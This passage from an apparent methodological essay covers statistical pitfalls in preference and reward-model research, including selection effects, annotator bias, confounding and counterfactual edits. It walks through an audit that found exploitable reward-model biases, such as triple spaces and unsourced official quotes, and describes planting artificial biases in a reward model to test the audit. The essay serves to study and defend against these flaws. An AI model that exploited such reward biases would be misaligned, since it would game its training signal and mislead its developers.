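Thinned win rates let researchers choose features from a fixed list in any way they like. When a language model invents the features, fission is the only one of these methods that could in principle apply. The language model would read pairs in which a known share of winners had been swapped at random, and the final analysis would account for those altered labels. This approach depends heavily on the logistic model, and it still fails if the language model memorized the original labels in training. Collecting new comparisons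 is usually easier and more convincing.

### Rerunning the search on shuffled choices

If the whole search is automatic, the researcher can at least test whether it finds more than it would in meaningless data. To do this, they shuffle the choices and rerun every step, including proposing features, merging similar ones, filtering them and fitting the final regression. They repeat this many times and record the strongest result each time.

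This is the permutation test of the largest statistic, applied to the entire search instead of a fixed table of features, so the p-value has the same formula and the shuffling again has to keep each rater's choices together. If the real search finds 15 "significant" features and shuffled searches typically find 12, something in the procedure is producing false positives.

The work needed to repeat the search on shuffled choices depends on where the features come from. If an SAE learned the features without seeing the choices, only the regressions need repeating, because the features and their annotations stay the same. If a language model proposed the features after seeing which responses won, each shuffled search produces new features that need new annotations. Marking 200 features on 2,000 pairs takes 400,000 judgements, so 99 reruns would take about 40 million. Doing 19 reruns would take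 7.6 million, but the smallest possible p-value would then be 1/20, or 0.05.

A language model that remembers a public dataset may propose features that fit the true labels even when the prompt shows shuffled ones. This can spoil the test by giving the real search an unfair advantage over the shuffled searches. As with repeated splits, a person can't rerun their own search.

Even when the test is valid, a small p-value means only that the choices are related to something in the responses, not that each reported feature matters. Suppose raters care only about length. A language model shown the responses they actually chose might propose "thorough", "detailed" and "gives several examples". All three would beat the best results from shuffled searches because they correlate with length. Shuffling removes the preference for length along with any others, so it can't show what the search would find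 if length were the only real preference.

Shuffled searches also don't give an effect size. In them, the best of 200 features with no effect typically appears to be 3.3 points from 50%, but how much a search exaggerates a real feature's effect depends on the true size of that effect. Subtracting 3.3 points from a measured effect of 8.9 points would leave 5.6, even though an effect eight standard errors from zero needs almost no correction.

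### Matching the method to the search

| Situation | Method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of features, each with its own test; the question is which are real | Holm's method or the permutation of the largest statistic | Estimates stay exaggerated |
| The same list; the question is how large the effects that passed a fixed cut-off are | Conditional estimate and interval | Unstable near the cut-off |
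| Only the top feature matters | Inference on winners, preferably the hybrid interval | Little information in a near tie |
| The lasso chose the features with a fixed penalty | Conditional inference, or score thinning for logistic regression | Approximate for binary choices |
| An analyst tried various regressions on a fixed set of features | Simultaneous inference over all regressions | Wide intervals when features overlap |
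| An analyst wants to browse a fixed list before choosing | Thinned win rates | Accuracy of half the sample; needs correct standard errors |
| One feature is far ahead in a very large dataset | Locally simultaneous inference | Rarely helps in small datasets |
| A language model proposed features after seeing the winners | New comparisons; shuffled reruns as a check on the search | Reruns give no effect sizes and don't confirm individual features |
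| A person proposed features after reading the winners | New comparisons | No valid substitute in the same data |

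## Errors that a held-out test does not catch

A held-out test removes the effect of luck but not measurement errors. If the same LLM annotator labels the discovery and test sets, or the same chatbots wrote the responses in both, whatever made a feature falsely look preferred the first time will do so again.

Suppose raters choose the better of two responses 70% of the time, and that sounding thoughtful makes no difference to them. An accurate annotator would mark "sounds thoughtful" in the better response about half the time. But good answers tend to read well, and this annotator marks the better response in 55% of pairs. The feature's win rate is then

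$$0.55 \times 0.70 + 0.45 \times 0.30 = 0.52.$$

In 10,000 pairs, the standard error is 0.5 points, so a result of 52% is four standard errors from chance (p = 0.00006). Every fresh sample of 10,000 pairs will give about 52% again. In 100,000 pairs, 52% would be almost 13 standard errors from chance.

A wide search also selects for such errors. Suppose raters care about none of the 200 features in the running example, and the annotator's lean towards the better response varies between features, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2.5 points. This adds a spread of 1 point to the win rates. Combined with the 1.118 points due to chance, it makes the total spread 1.5 points, so the strongest feature will typically be 4.4 points from 50%. On average, about 1.9 of those points come from the annotator, roughly twice the error of a typical feature. This feature would reach p < 0.05 more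 than 40% of the time with 2,000 fresh comparisons, and almost always with 50,000. Shrinkage doesn't solve the problem, because a hierarchical model would treat the extra spread as real differences in preference, as it did in the earlier example with the same 1.5-point spread.

### How often annotator errors change a conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested this on 37 annotation tasks from published social science, all with existing human labels. They had 18 language models label the same texts, using several prompts for each task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

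Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest models about half the time. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels showed a difference and those where they didn't. With GPT-4o's labels, 26% of the differences that were not significant with human labels became significant. GPT-4o's labels also missed 32% of the differences that human labels showed and reversed the direction of 4%.

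Random labels produced a false difference in only 8% of cases, because random errors mostly hide effects. GPT-4o's much higher rate suggests that its errors were related to the groups being compared, just as the errors for "sounds thoughtful" are related to quality. High accuracy doesn't rule this out. In one task, some labels scored 93% on F1, a common measure of accuracy, and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

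Researchers can also search over annotators, trying models and prompts until one gives a significant result. Baumann and colleagues found that for 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. A preference researcher should fix the annotator in advance and, as Baumann and colleagues recommend, report the results from every model and prompt they tried.

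The 31% figure probably overstates the problem somewhat, because the human labels are only a sample too. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, the study counts a false positive, although the two results barely differ. False positives were most common near the significance threshold, where their rate approached 70%. The study also used models that are now old and treated labels as the outcome of a regression, whereas preference research uses them as the predictor. Its error rates may therefore not carry over to preference research, although the same mechanism applies.

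### Correcting the annotator with human marks

The remedy is to have people mark a random sample of the pairs and use the disagreements to correct the full set. For pair $i$, let $\hat f_i$ be the annotator's mark (+1 if response A shows the feature more, −1 if B does, 0 if neither), $f_i$ the human mark, and $w_i$ the outcome, +1 if A won and −1 if B won. The researcher has annotator marks for all $N$ pairs and human marks for a random sample $S$ of $n$ pairs. The corrected average is

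$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat f_i\, w_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} (f_i - \hat f_i)\, w_i.$$

The first term is the result computed from the annotator's labels, and the second estimates how far the annotator's errors shift that result. If the feature differs in every pair, the win rate is $(1+\hat\mu)/2$. Otherwise the researcher first divides $\hat\mu$ by the share of pairs in which the feature differs, and that share needs the same kind of correction.

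This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Design-based supervised learning (DSL) builds the correction into each pair's mark:

$$\tilde f_i = \hat f_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(f_i - \hat f_i),$$

where $R_i$ is 1 if a person marked pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the pair entered the human sample. If that probability is $n/N$ for every pair, averaging $\tilde f_i w_i$ gives exactly the same $\hat\mu$. DSL also allows unequal probabilities, so people can check more of the doubtful cases. It remains valid however biased the annotator is, provided that every pair has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Sending people only the hardest pairs would break this condition. Both methods have versions for regressions with controls such as length.

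In the example with 10,000 pairs, the second term is −0.04 on average, which cancels the annotator's error and brings the win rate back from 52% to 50%. But the correction is imprecise. Suppose people mark 500 pairs and disagree with the annotator on 20% of them. The corrected win rate then has a standard error of 2.0 points, compared with 0.5 for the uncorrected one. Using the 500 human marks alone would give a standard error of 2.2 points, so the 10,000 machine marks add very little. If people disagreed with the annotator on only 5% of pairs, the corrected win rate would have a standard error of 1.1 points.

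Giving the annotator's marks less weight helps when they are poor. With 20% disagreement, multiplying $\hat f_i$ by 0.6 in both terms reduces the standard error from 2.0 points to 1.8 without biasing the estimate. The researcher still can't distinguish a win rate of 52% from one of 50% with 500 human marks, and would need about 3,900 human marks for an 80% chance of detecting the annotator's 2-point error.

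Baumann and colleagues' results fit this arithmetic. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the false-positive rate was about 10%. Mixing human and model labels without a correction gave a rate of 30% to 40%. DSL and a related method brought false positives down to the intended level, but increased the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. For a preference study, this is a reason to apply the correction to a short list of selected features and accept that small effects will remain uncertain.

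The corrected estimate also depends on the accuracy of the human marks. People who find better answers more thoughtful will reproduce the annotator's error. Knowing which response won may introduce another error, so people should mark the feature without seeing the outcome.

### When the description is wrong

A finding can mislead even when annotators apply its description perfectly, because the description can name the wrong property. In Community Alignment, the SAE search found a difference of −34 points for responses that emphasize sustainability and eco-friendly options. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. They had already doubted that the difference meant the raters didn't care about the environment, since 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

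This explanation is plausible because the four answers to each prompt had to express different values, so some would raise the environment even when the prompt did not call for it. Raters may have been rejecting the digression. The SAE could not easily represent whether a mention of sustainability was a digression, because that depends on the prompt, and Movva and colleagues gave the SAE only the responses.

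New pairs from Community Alignment would show the same −34-point effect for sustainability. A more useful test would estimate the effect separately for prompts where environmental impact matters to the request and prompts where it doesn't, with an annotator sorting them from the prompt alone. The average would still be about −34 if, for example, sustainability raised the win rate by 10 points on the 5% of prompts where it was relevant and lowered it by 36 points on the rest. Until someone runs this test, irrelevance is the better explanation but isn't established. The raters' politics are weak evidence, because a left-leaning person may also not want eco-friendly options in a reply about something else.

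A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to penalize sustainability itself, and Movva and colleagues warn that it might do so on prompts where the topic is important.

The effect of −31 points for refusals on Chatbot Arena needs a similar qualification, because at the feature's highest values the refused requests were toxic and the competing response often complied with them. The result is therefore weak evidence of how voters react to a chatbot that refuses a harmless request. Responses that avoid sexual roleplay had a difference of −14 points, which might only have reflected the dislike of refusals. Movva and colleagues tested this by controlling for refusals and, separately, by removing the 8.8% of pairs in which either response explicitly refused. The effect remained in both tests.

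### Length, quality and the model that wrote the response

A feature can also look preferred because it accompanies something else that raters want, which is called confounding. Length is the most familiar case. A regression can control for it, but a single length term assumes that each extra word changes the log-odds of an answer being preferred by the same amount. If raters like longer answers only up to a point, features typical of medium-length answers will still look preferred. Comparing only pairs of answers of nearly equal length avoids this assumption but discards most of the data.

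Quality is harder to control because nobody measures it directly. Part of it depends on which chatbot wrote the response, and the style control that LMSYS added to its leaderboard deals with that part. The regression gives each chatbot $m$ a rating $\theta_m$ and adds the differences in style:

$$\Pr(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\big(\theta_{m(A)} - \theta_{m(B)} + \gamma \ell + \beta z\big).$$

LMSYS wanted to estimate the ratings $\theta$ without the advantage that long, heavily formatted answers give. A researcher studying preferences can use the same regression to estimate $\beta$ without the advantage that a feature gets from appearing in the answers of strong chatbots. In the earlier example, a trait won 54% of the time only because a more accurate chatbot showed more of it in 90% of pairs. The trait's coefficient in this regression is zero, because the more accurate chatbot wins 55% of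 the time whether or not its answer shows more of the trait. The correction depends on the 10% of pairs in which the other chatbot shows more of the trait, so 2,000 comparisons provide only as much information about the trait as 720 would if each chatbot showed more of it in half the pairs. If the more accurate chatbot always showed more of the trait, the regression could not separate the trait's effect from the chatbot's.

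Style control does not account for differences in quality among a single chatbot's answers. A chatbot may write a longer answer when it has more correct information to give, and the regression's length coefficient will then include some of the effect of that extra information.

A set of difficult pairs can show whether a reward model relies on style. *BiasReducer* (2026) takes pairs from Chatbot Arena in which the voter chose the shorter response, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown formatting. A reward model that simply favoured long, formatted answers would get all of these pairs wrong. Even an ideal model would not score 100%, however, because selecting pairs that go against the usual pattern also selects for voters' mistakes.

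The source of an output can strongly predict whether people prefer it. *IsoVRBench* (2026) examines preferences between AI-generated videos, where the share of comparisons that a generator wins ranges from 17% to 81% in one benchmark. A rule that used no information from the videos and picked whichever generator had the better record against the other correctly predicted 74% to 78% of people's choices on held-out comparisons. It was more accurate than the best reward model in the study. Any visual feature typical of the strong generators would pass the same held-out test.

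Reward models for text can learn such associations too. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained small reward models on 25 overlapping subsets of each of the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets. Each pair appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from five, so they could compare a reward model's accuracy on pairs it had and hadn't seen. They also looked for features that predicted accuracy on seen or unseen pairs.

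In PRISM, the identity of the responding model was among the strongest predictors. The reward models favoured particular language models, mostly the ones that people favoured. When a rater had chosen a response from a less popular model, the reward models often got the pair wrong unless they had been trained on that pair. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models learned to associate each model's stylistic quirks with winning and memorized the exceptions. They describe these results as associations rather than causal effects, and the estimates are noisy because each pair had only five held-out runs.

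Their result concerns individual language models, but style also reveals which laboratory made the model. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that three current models identified text from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with at least 98% accuracy, although they could rarely name the exact model. This is evidence that text contains information about the laboratory, but not that reward models use it. Fein and colleagues come closer to showing that reward models use such information. They reported that the reward models they tested scored responses differently depending on how much the writing resembled that of particular language models. Unlike the length bias, this sensitivity remained when they removed a single direction from the reward model's internal representation.

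All of Community Alignment's responses come from one model, so differences between the models writing the responses can't confound results there, but differences between recruitment waves might. Verhoeven and colleagues found that the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from raters with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. An apparent effect of education in this dataset may therefore be a difference between the two waves, which is another reason for caution about the group differences that Movva and colleagues report.

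Confounding has a different meaning for a reward model, because the model can learn to reward a feature that merely accompanies good answers, even though the raters whose choices it was trained on may be indifferent to that feature. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) shows this in language models that choose products. In the training pairs, the correct choice depended only on which product met the user's requirements. When products from one source were correct in 80% of pairs, the models learned to favour that source, and when they were correct in 20%, the models learned to avoid it. The models kept this preference when choosing between products that met the requirements equally well.

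A better held-out set differs from the original data in whatever might be causing the error. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest holding out whole response models or groups of users instead of random rows. If a feature is preferred only in comparisons that involve one laboratory's chatbots, that test should reveal it. Another option is to compare two answers from the same chatbot.

### Editing the response

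With a reward model, the researcher can test a feature more directly by editing it in or out of a response and scoring both versions. But the language model that makes the edit also changes other things. When asked to turn a list into prose, it may also fix typos and smooth the wording. The difference between the two scores then combines the effect of the list with the effect of these other changes.

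RATE, a method that Reber and colleagues published in 2024, deals with this by rewriting twice. For a response $y$ that has the feature, the rewriter first removes it, giving $\mathrm{Re}(y, 0)$, and then puts it back into the edited text. The researcher compares the two rewritten versions and ignores the original:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\, r\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i, 0), 1)\big) - r\big(\mathrm{Re}(y_i, 0)\big) \Big].$$

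For responses that start without the feature, the rewriter adds it first and then removes it.

Suppose a response with bullet points scores 2.0, the bullet points add 0.3, and the rewriter's polish adds 0.5. A rewrite without bullet points scores 2.0 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 2.2, so comparing it with the original would wrongly suggest that bullet points lower the score. A second rewrite that puts them back scores 2.5, and the difference between the two rewrites is the correct 0.3. This works only if both rewrites have the same polish. If the second also improved the wording enough to add 0.1, the estimate would be 0.4.

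Rewriting twice also can't isolate a feature that is inseparable from the content. For example, removing a refusal means supplying the answer, and restoring the refusal in the second rewrite removes that answer, so the difference reflects the answer as much as the refusal. The researcher should check a sample of the edits to see whether the feature changed and what else changed with it. Using a second rewriter also gives some protection against the habits of the first.

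*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) tests explanations of individual scores by editing responses in both directions. A language model first proposes behaviours that might explain why a reward model scored two responses differently. For each proposal, a rewriter adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. Proposals that pass both tests become positive examples for training the explaining model, and the others become negative examples.

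Most plausible explanations failed at least one of the two edit tests. Of those GPT-4o proposed, between 35% and 38% passed both, depending on the reward model. Training the explaining model built on Qwen3-4B on the test results raised its pass rate from 32% to 48% for one reward model and by less for the other two. For the reward model with the 48% pass rate, the trained model's explanations predicted which response had the higher score 92% of the time, nearly twice as often as they passed both tests. An explanation can evidently predict which response scores higher without naming anything that changes the score.

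Requiring success in both directions is sensible because, if rewriting by itself lowered every score, removing a behaviour would always appear to work but adding one would usually fail. The requirement is less effective against edits that change scores unpredictably. If any change in the expected direction counts as a success, an irrelevant edit that raised or lowered the score at random would pass both tests a quarter of the time. Success on one pair of responses is also weak evidence about a feature in general, so the researcher needs the average effect over many held-out prompts.

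That average has to keep its sign. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models that rely less on style, edits out the surface style of the chosen response and measures sensitivity by the absolute change in its lead over the rejected one:

$$\Delta = \big|\, m - m^{\text{cf}} \,\big|,$$

where $m$ is the lead before the edit and $m^{\text{cf}}$ the lead after it. As a signal for training this may work well, but as a test of a preference it would mislead. If rewriting moves scores up and down at random with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average $\Delta$ is 0.4 even when the reward model is indifferent to style. The signed changes would average zero.

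To test human raters, the researcher has to show people the edited pairs and collect new choices. This costs far more than scoring text with a reward model, but it is the most direct way to find out whether lists, for example, lead raters to choose an answer or only appear in answers they choose for other reasons.

### Changing a feature inside the model

Editing text tests whether a reward model responds to a property of the response, but a developer who plans to switch off an SAE feature inside the model needs to know how the output changes when that feature changes. The earlier example of 39 features linked to the word "Turkish" showed that the feature with the strongest association can have almost no effect.

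Guo and colleagues explain why even a perfectly replicated association may not show what would happen if a feature were switched off. Ordinary prompts show how a model behaves only for the combinations of internal values they produce, and switching off a feature can create a combination that never occurs naturally. Two models could give identical outputs on every ordinary prompt and still react in opposite ways to the change, so no statistic calculated from those outputs could distinguish them.

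The missing information is available from the model itself. The gradient describes how the output responds to a tiny change in each internal value, and computing it takes one backward pass through the network per prompt. If $H$ holds the internal values, $F(H)$ is the output and $\Delta(H)$ is the planned change, the predicted average effect is

$$\alpha = E\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big].$$

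Guo and colleagues switched off single features, and when the output changed, the gradient had correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases. The earlier figure of 17–35% for associations comes from a linear regression of the output on the feature's activity.

The figure is below the 50% expected from random guessing, but this doesn't mean that associations usually point the wrong way. Many of the failures probably occurred because the regression used only a feature's activity at the last word of the prompt. If the feature was active only at earlier words, the regression predicted no change, which can't match the sign of a real one. This failure is realistic because researchers often measure features at one position and then switch them off everywhere.

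Features chosen by gradient also had larger average effects on held-out prompts than features chosen by correlation, rank tests or regression. The gradient describes the response to small changes and is less reliable for large ones, so researchers still have to make the change and measure the result.

The experiments used language models (GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1), not reward models. The same calculation is possible for a reward model, because its score also has a gradient, but it may not be right 91–97% of the time there. After Fein and colleagues removed the directions for length and hedging, they rescored the responses and measured how the reward model's choices had changed, so they did not have to rely on such a prediction.

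## A reward-model audit followed from search to final test

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used a language model to search for flaws in Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model with public weights. They filtered the results and tested the remaining candidates on prompts that the search had not used. The appendix lists the results for every candidate that reached the final test, so readers can redo much of the arithmetic and see which findings depend on the choice of test.

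### What counts as a bias

A reward model should favour some features, such as correct answers. Wang and colleagues therefore call a feature a bias only if the reward model favours it and a second model, the judge, disfavours it. Their judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured both on counterfactual pairs. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, a rewriter adds feature $A$ to produce $y_A$. The two measures are

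$$R(A) = E\big[r(x, y_A) - r(x, y)\big], \qquad J(A) = \Pr(\text{judge prefers } y_A \text{ to } y).$$

A feature $A$ counts as a bias if $R(A)$ is above zero and $J(A)$ is below 50%. In principle, the rewriter should also remove the feature from responses that already have it. Most responses lacked the features to begin with, so Wang and colleagues saved money by using the original response as the version without the feature. The score therefore includes the effects of any other changes the rewriter makes, which rewriting twice is meant to cancel.

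They considered comparing natural responses with and without each feature instead, but a feature like triple spaces between words almost never occurs naturally.

Each finding is a disagreement between two models, the reward model and the judge, and the reward model is wrong only if the judge is right. Few people would side with the reward model on triple spaces. The reward model also favours telling people who believe in a conspiracy theory to see a mental health professional if the topic distresses them. The judge preferred responses without this advice about four times in five, but some readers might think the advice is sensible.

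### How the search worked

Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics by hand, from Python debugging to the meaning of dreams, and generated prompts for each. Six open language models of various sizes supplied the responses. Another language model then read several responses to the same prompt, sorted by score, and proposed features that might explain the order. Wang and colleagues steered these proposals towards flaws by reversing the scores, so that the responses the reward model had scored highest appeared to be the worst.

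The search for each topic started with 64 proposals and ran for five rounds. In each round, the program merged near-duplicates and measured the remaining features on a small batch of prompts, 16 in the first round and 32 in the others. It removed up to 40% of the features for having the weakest effect on the reward model and up to 30% for being the most popular with the judge. From the rest it kept those with the best combinations of a high score and a low judge win rate. From the second round on, a language model also wrote four variations of each of the 16 survivors. A topic's pool was therefore

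$$64 + 4 \times (16 \times 4) = 320$$

candidates, of which at most ten remained at the end. Over 20 topics, that is 6,400 candidates.

Measurements on such small batches are noisy. In the final test, which used about 250 responses per candidate, the score gaps for triple spaces had a standard deviation of about 2.4. With one response for each of 32 prompts, the standard error would be 0.43. The highest-scoring of 64 features with no real effect would typically appear to raise the score by 1.0, almost as much as triple spaces actually do.

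Luck played a large part in finding the triple-space feature. One of the sampled responses contained a typo, which led to the proposal "contains minor spelling or typographical errors". That feature lowered the reward model's score by 0.40, and the next one, "contains repeated or doubled words", lowered it by 0.76. The search presumably kept both because the judge almost never preferred them. The next variation, extra spaces between words, raised the score by 0.91, and triple spaces raised it by 0.41. In the final test, triple spaces raised the score by between 1.00 and 1.27, so the search had underestimated this feature's effect.

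Wang and colleagues also compared this search with two others that tried the same number of candidates in fewer rounds. The five-round search did best and the single-round search worst. They ran each configuration only once and say that firm conclusions would need more runs.

### From 17 candidates to ten findings

For validation, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast each made every edit. Wang and colleagues pooled the results, applied a Bonferroni correction and then manually filtered the candidates that passed. This left 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics, though the manual filtering makes the search harder to repeat.

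The final test used unseen prompts from the same topics. Of the 17 candidates, 13 had a significant effect on the reward model, 12 on the judge, and 10 on both. The table shows seven of the candidates, with results for the three rewriters in the order GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast.

| Candidate | Change in reward score | Judge's win rate | Significant for |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2: ends with "Hope this helps!" | +0.96, +0.93, +0.88 | 50%, 50%, 50% | reward model |
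| B4: quotes a named official as evidence, without a source | +1.29, +1.24, +1.10 | 18%, 14%, 8% | both |
| B7: uses technical terms from psychology | +2.22, +0.42, +0.24 | 21%, 29%, 23% | judge |
| B9: triple spaces between words | +1.27, +1.20, +1.00 | 2%, 2%, 2% | both |
| B13: encourages a conspiracy believer to gather evidence | +1.73, +2.08, −0.17 | 32%, 55%, 11% | both |
| B15: describes mistakes that get wrongdoers caught | +1.87, +1.57, +0.12 | 23%, 57%, 21% | both |
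| B17: long paragraphs in lists of TikTok ideas | +6.37, +0.27, +0.99 | 33%, 18%, 27% | judge |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 1.2 means the reward model gives the triple-spaced version a 77% chance of being the better response. The judge chose that version 2% of the time.

### Requiring two rewriters out of three to agree

One rewriter may botch an edit, so Wang and colleagues wanted evidence of a bias from at least two of the three. They used a partial conjunction test, a method that Benjamini and Heller developed in 2008. Its null hypothesis is that fewer than $r$ of $n$ effects are real. Djordjilović, Sofer and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Directional replicability*, give the simplest version, which sorts the $n$ p-values from smallest to largest and computes

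$$p^{\,r/n} = (n - r + 1)\, p_{(r)}.$$

With three rewriters and $r = 2$, this is twice the middle p-value. If the null hypothesis is true, at most one rewriter has a real effect. That effect could be large enough to make its p-value arbitrarily small, so the test ignores the smallest of the three. At least two rewriters have no real effect, and the middle p-value can fall below 0.005 only if at least one of those two has a p-value below 0.005. The chance of that is at most 2 × 0.005 = 0.01, even if the rewriters' results are correlated.

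The choice of $r$ determines what a significant result means. Setting $r = 1$ gives the usual test of whether any effect is real, while $r = n$ requires even the largest p-value to be below the threshold (*Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis*, 2021). *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) uses the same idea to test whether one algorithm beats another on at least a chosen number of datasets.

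B17, for example, fails the test. Its three effects were +6.37, +0.27 and +0.99, with standard errors of about 0.42, 0.36 and 0.35, so they lie about 15, 0.8 and 2.8 standard errors from zero. The one-sided p-values, in the expected direction, are practically zero, 0.22 and 0.0026. Doubling the median of these, 0.0026, gives 0.0052. Multiplying that by the number of candidates, 17, gives 0.088, which is well above the paper's threshold of 0.01.

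A simple average of the three effects would be +2.5, more than eight standard errors from zero even after allowing for correlation between the rewriters, but most of it comes from GPT-5 mini's edits. The edits also appear less reliable for B17 than for the other 16 candidates. In the paper's checks, about 30% of the original responses already had B17 and only 77% had it after rewriting, compared with at least 91% for each of the other features. GPT-5 mini may have made the paragraphs longer by adding ideas, which a reward model could favour regardless of paragraph length.

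The test also lets a candidate pass when one rewriter's edits show no clear effect. Six of the ten findings show clear effects on the reward model with all three rewriters. The other four passed only because the test allows one failure, and B13 slightly lowered the score with Grok's edits.

B13 and B15 have a more serious problem, because Wang and colleagues tested the reward model and the judge separately. With Claude Haiku's edits for B13, both the reward model and the judge preferred the edited version, the judge 55% of the time. With Grok's edits, the judge disfavoured the edited version, but the reward model didn't favour it. For both B13 and B15, only GPT-5 mini's edits produced a bias as the paper defines it. A stricter test takes the larger of the reward model's and the judge's p-values for each rewriter, then doubles the median of the three. On the published figures, B13 and B15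 fail this test and eight findings remain.

A researcher studying human raters can use the same method when three LLM annotators mark each feature. Suppose the researcher requires two of the three annotators to agree and hasn't predicted the direction. In the running example of 200 features with 2,000 comparisons each, the labels from at least two annotators would have to give win rates at least 4.3 points from 50%, on the same side, compared with 4.1 points for a single annotator. Djordjilović and colleagues prove that a test of two out of three needs no extra correction for leaving the direction open, which would bring the requirement back to 4.1 points. But their proof assumes independent studies, and three annotators reading the same responses are not independent.

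### What the drop from 17 to ten measures

It is tempting to treat the seven lost candidates as the cost of selection, as though 41% of the validated findings had been flukes. But the final test was also stricter than validation, because it required agreement between rewriters instead of pooling them. If Wang and colleagues had pooled the rewriters in the final test too, B1, B7 and B17 would apparently have passed as well, making 13 out of 17. (B1, which adds a section of notes to the documentation inside Python code, is a close call.)

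The remaining four all failed because the judge did not reliably prefer responses without them, with average win rates between 45% and 50%. Their low win rates during the search may have been partly due to chance, since the search favoured features with low judge win rates on small batches. Three of the four still had strong effects on the reward model, so the fresh data supported the earlier evidence that it favours those features.

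A cleaner way to measure selection would be to apply the same test to the validation data and the final data, and compare the average effect across all 17 candidates in each. A lower average in the final data would be the winner's curse. The number of candidates that pass is a poor substitute because it also depends on the threshold and the sample size.

### Two details of the statistics

The appendix describes the Bonferroni correction in two ways. According to the text, it was applied within each topic, but according to the caption of the results table, every p-value was multiplied by 17. The printed values fit the caption, as the calculation for B17 shows. Correcting for only the finalists in each topic would still leave ten findings, but B17 and B1 would narrowly miss. B17's p-value would be 0.0104 against a threshold of 0.01, and B1 would pass for the reward model but fail for the judge.

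The second detail affects the validation step. The score gaps from any two rewriters have a correlation of about 0.5, because a response that gains from one rewriter's edit tends to gain from another's. Wang and colleagues calculated this correlation over all 17 candidates together, so part of it reflects differences in the candidates' average effects. Three rewrites of one response are related observations, like several comparisons by one rater, and at this correlation they carry only as much information as 1.5 independent ones. An analysis that treated them as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4.

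Suppose ten candidates from one topic go to validation, each with a corrected threshold of 0.005. If the standard errors were too small by this factor, a candidate with no effect would pass almost 5% of the time instead of 0.5%. The chance of at least one false positive among the ten would rise from 5% to about 38%.

It is unclear from the paper whether validation counted the three rewrites of each response as independent comparisons, so anyone who relies on that step should check the released code. One published interval suggests that this is possible. In a follow-up test of made-up details, the judge's win rate was 15.6%, with an interval from 13.2% to 18.4%. That width fits about 750 independent comparisons, three times the 250 or so responses that the audit used for each topic, so the follow-up test apparently counted each rewrite separately. The ten final results don't have this problem,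 because the partial conjunction test keeps each rewriter's results separate.

### A real effect that depends on the topic

Wang and colleagues found the triple-space bias using prompts asking for political opinions, then tested it on all 20 topics, with 240 responses for each. It raised the score by 2.37 for conspiracy theories and 2.31 for questions about the model's consciousness, but lowered it by 2.20 for Python debugging, 2.34 for science explanations and 3.68 for workplace emails. The effect was clearly positive in 11 topics, clearly negative in seven and uncertain in two.

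The average over the 20 topics is +0.07. If the topics were a random sample, its standard error would be about 0.36, so there is no evidence that the reward model generally scores responses higher for triple spaces. In the abstract of *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang and colleagues write that the model "often mistakenly favors responses with redundant spacing". "Often" is fair for 11 topics out of 20, but someone who read only the abstract would not expect the opposite effect in seven others.

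A held-out test can't detect this if all its prompts come from the topic where the search found the feature. The test was still valid for political opinions, so its result would be useful to a developer who trains a chatbot on such prompts, but it would mislead a developer working on an email assistant.

The findings may also be less distinct than their descriptions suggest. In many of the printed examples, the original response is a bare refusal such as "I can't help with that", and the rewriter adds a sentence. This happens with the unsourced quotation, the advice to see a professional and the mistakes that get people caught. The rewriter had instructions to preserve length, but adding a sentence to a five-word refusal more than doubles it. The reward model may prefer almost any longer reply to a bare refusal. A control edit that adds a bland sentence of the same length would test this,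 because only the difference in reward between the two edits would be due to the feature.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini grade the quality of the edits. It gave full marks to 86% of its own edits, 86% of Grok's and 78% of Claude Haiku's. These grades are weak evidence that only the intended feature changed, partly because GPT-5 mini graded its own edits.

### Planting biases to measure the audit's own errors

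Nobody knows how many biases an audit of a real reward model has missed. Researchers can find out how often the audit misses biases by planting some and checking whether it finds them.

Wang and colleagues did this for the first step of their search, in which a language model proposes features. They planted three biases that a simple text search can detect: opening with a word like "Sure", using section headers and using lists. They made two copies of one reward model, added a bonus $b$ to the first copy's score when the feature was present and subtracted $b$ from the second's, then added random noise to both:

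$$r_1 = r + b\,\mathbf{1}[A] + \varepsilon_1, \qquad r_2 = r - b\,\mathbf{1}[A] + \varepsilon_2.$$

The language model often proposed the planted feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. It did worse when nearly all or nearly none of the responses had the feature. This fits what happened with triple spaces, which were in none of the original responses and which the search found only through later variations.

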